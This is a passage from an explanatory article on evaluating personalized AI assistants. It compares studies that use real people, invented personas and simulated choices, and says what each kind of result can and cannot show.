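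A replayed user can't react to new replies. The participants chose among short replies from models available in 2023 and never saw HyperTrace's replies, so the researchers measured whether those resembled the chosen reply more than any rejected one. On a similarity scale from 0 to 5, the average difference was only 0.07, and for the other systems it was below zero. Even a clearly positive result wouldn't show that the person would have liked the new reply. As with AdaptArena's recordings, the system also can't ask questions.

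### What real records leave out

A recorded choice is only evidence of a preference. PRISM participants said in a survey how much they cared about qualities such as creativity and factual accuracy, and later rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choices. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two, which they suggest may be due to the particular conversations, the models or the design of the task. An agent that followed a participant's survey answers could therefore fail a test based on their choices, and vice versa.

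Real conversations also make it easier to draw false conclusions about someone. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues had a language model extract lasting facts about users from real and synthetic conversations. Human raters found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real. In most cases where raters were unsure, the model had generalized too far, for example by extracting "is learning French" from a single translation request. It also treated details from a fictional cover letter as facts about the user. The raters were strangers to the users and agreed with each other only modestly, so some of the facts they questioned may have been true.

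Another gap is that records only show how people answered the questions they happened to face. PReF needs several people's choices between the same replies to work out which qualities matter, but PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so their choices don't overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues filled the gap by having GPT-4o choose for the participants based on their profiles. This produced about 110,000 simulated choices, covering only 3% of the possible combinations of person and reply pair. PReF then won 80.2% of comparisons after ten choices. Because the choices were simulated, this result reflects GPT-4o's predictions of what participants would prefer more than their actual preferences.

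Peng and colleagues avoided the gap by showing everyone the same pairs, which took each person two and a half to four hours. Using shared pairs makes disagreement easy to measure, but it also means people judge screens they never asked for. Kirk and colleagues instead let people pick their own topics, which they acknowledge complicates controlled experiments.

Changes in preference are even harder to study. Liang and colleagues know when an agent's notes become outdated because they choose when to change the personas' preferences. Someone in JARVIS-Bench may have lost interest in running during the fourth week, but a single survey can't show when that happened. If the log shows fewer runs, the cause could also be an injury, bad weather or forgetting to log them. A researcher could follow people for longer and survey them repeatedly, but couldn't make their preferences change on a chosen day.

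### Mixing real and invented parts

Since real and invented users have different weaknesses, many studies combine them. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that learned from conversations with invented people. In a test with 34 real people, its personalized replies beat a non-personalized assistant's in 62% of comparisons. Like the people judging app screens, the participants tended to care about the same broad qualities but often had opposite preferences about them.

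*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) used real people but assigned their preferences. Nineteen participants each took on preferences about how an assistant should work with them and made sure that it followed them. They solved one problem in each of three sessions, both with an ordinary agent and with one that had a memory. With the memory, conversations became shorter from one session to the next, and participants' ratings of how well the agent followed and retained the preferences improved. They also noticed that preferences the agent had learned worked less well than ones they restated during the session.

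What a good result means depends on which part is invented.

| Real part | Invented part | Example | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's survey answers and half of the log | The other half of the log | JARVIS-Bench | Models can find preferences in events, many of which another model wrote to express them |
| Choices in the final test | Users the system learned from beforehand | PReF's volunteers, *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* | What the system learned from invented users helps with real ones |
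| Feedback in conversation | The preferences | *MultiSessionCollab* | An agent can learn a known preference from the way people express it |
| Profiles | Choices | PReF's use of PRISM | An agent suits a model's idea of these people |

Designs in which real people make the final judgment give the most direct evidence that users benefit, because mistakes in the invented material can make the system worse but can't make people prefer it. When the test itself includes invented material, as in JARVIS-Bench, the same mistakes can raise the system's score.

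Assigning preferences to participants gives the researcher a known right answer, while the feedback still comes from people, with all its vagueness and omissions. Researchers could also repeat PAHF's change of preferences with human participants by giving them a new list for the second half of a study. The agent would then have to notice the change from how people actually complain. But participants wouldn't care about the assigned list, so they might correct the agent more patiently and consistently than they would if it kept bringing them a drink they disliked.
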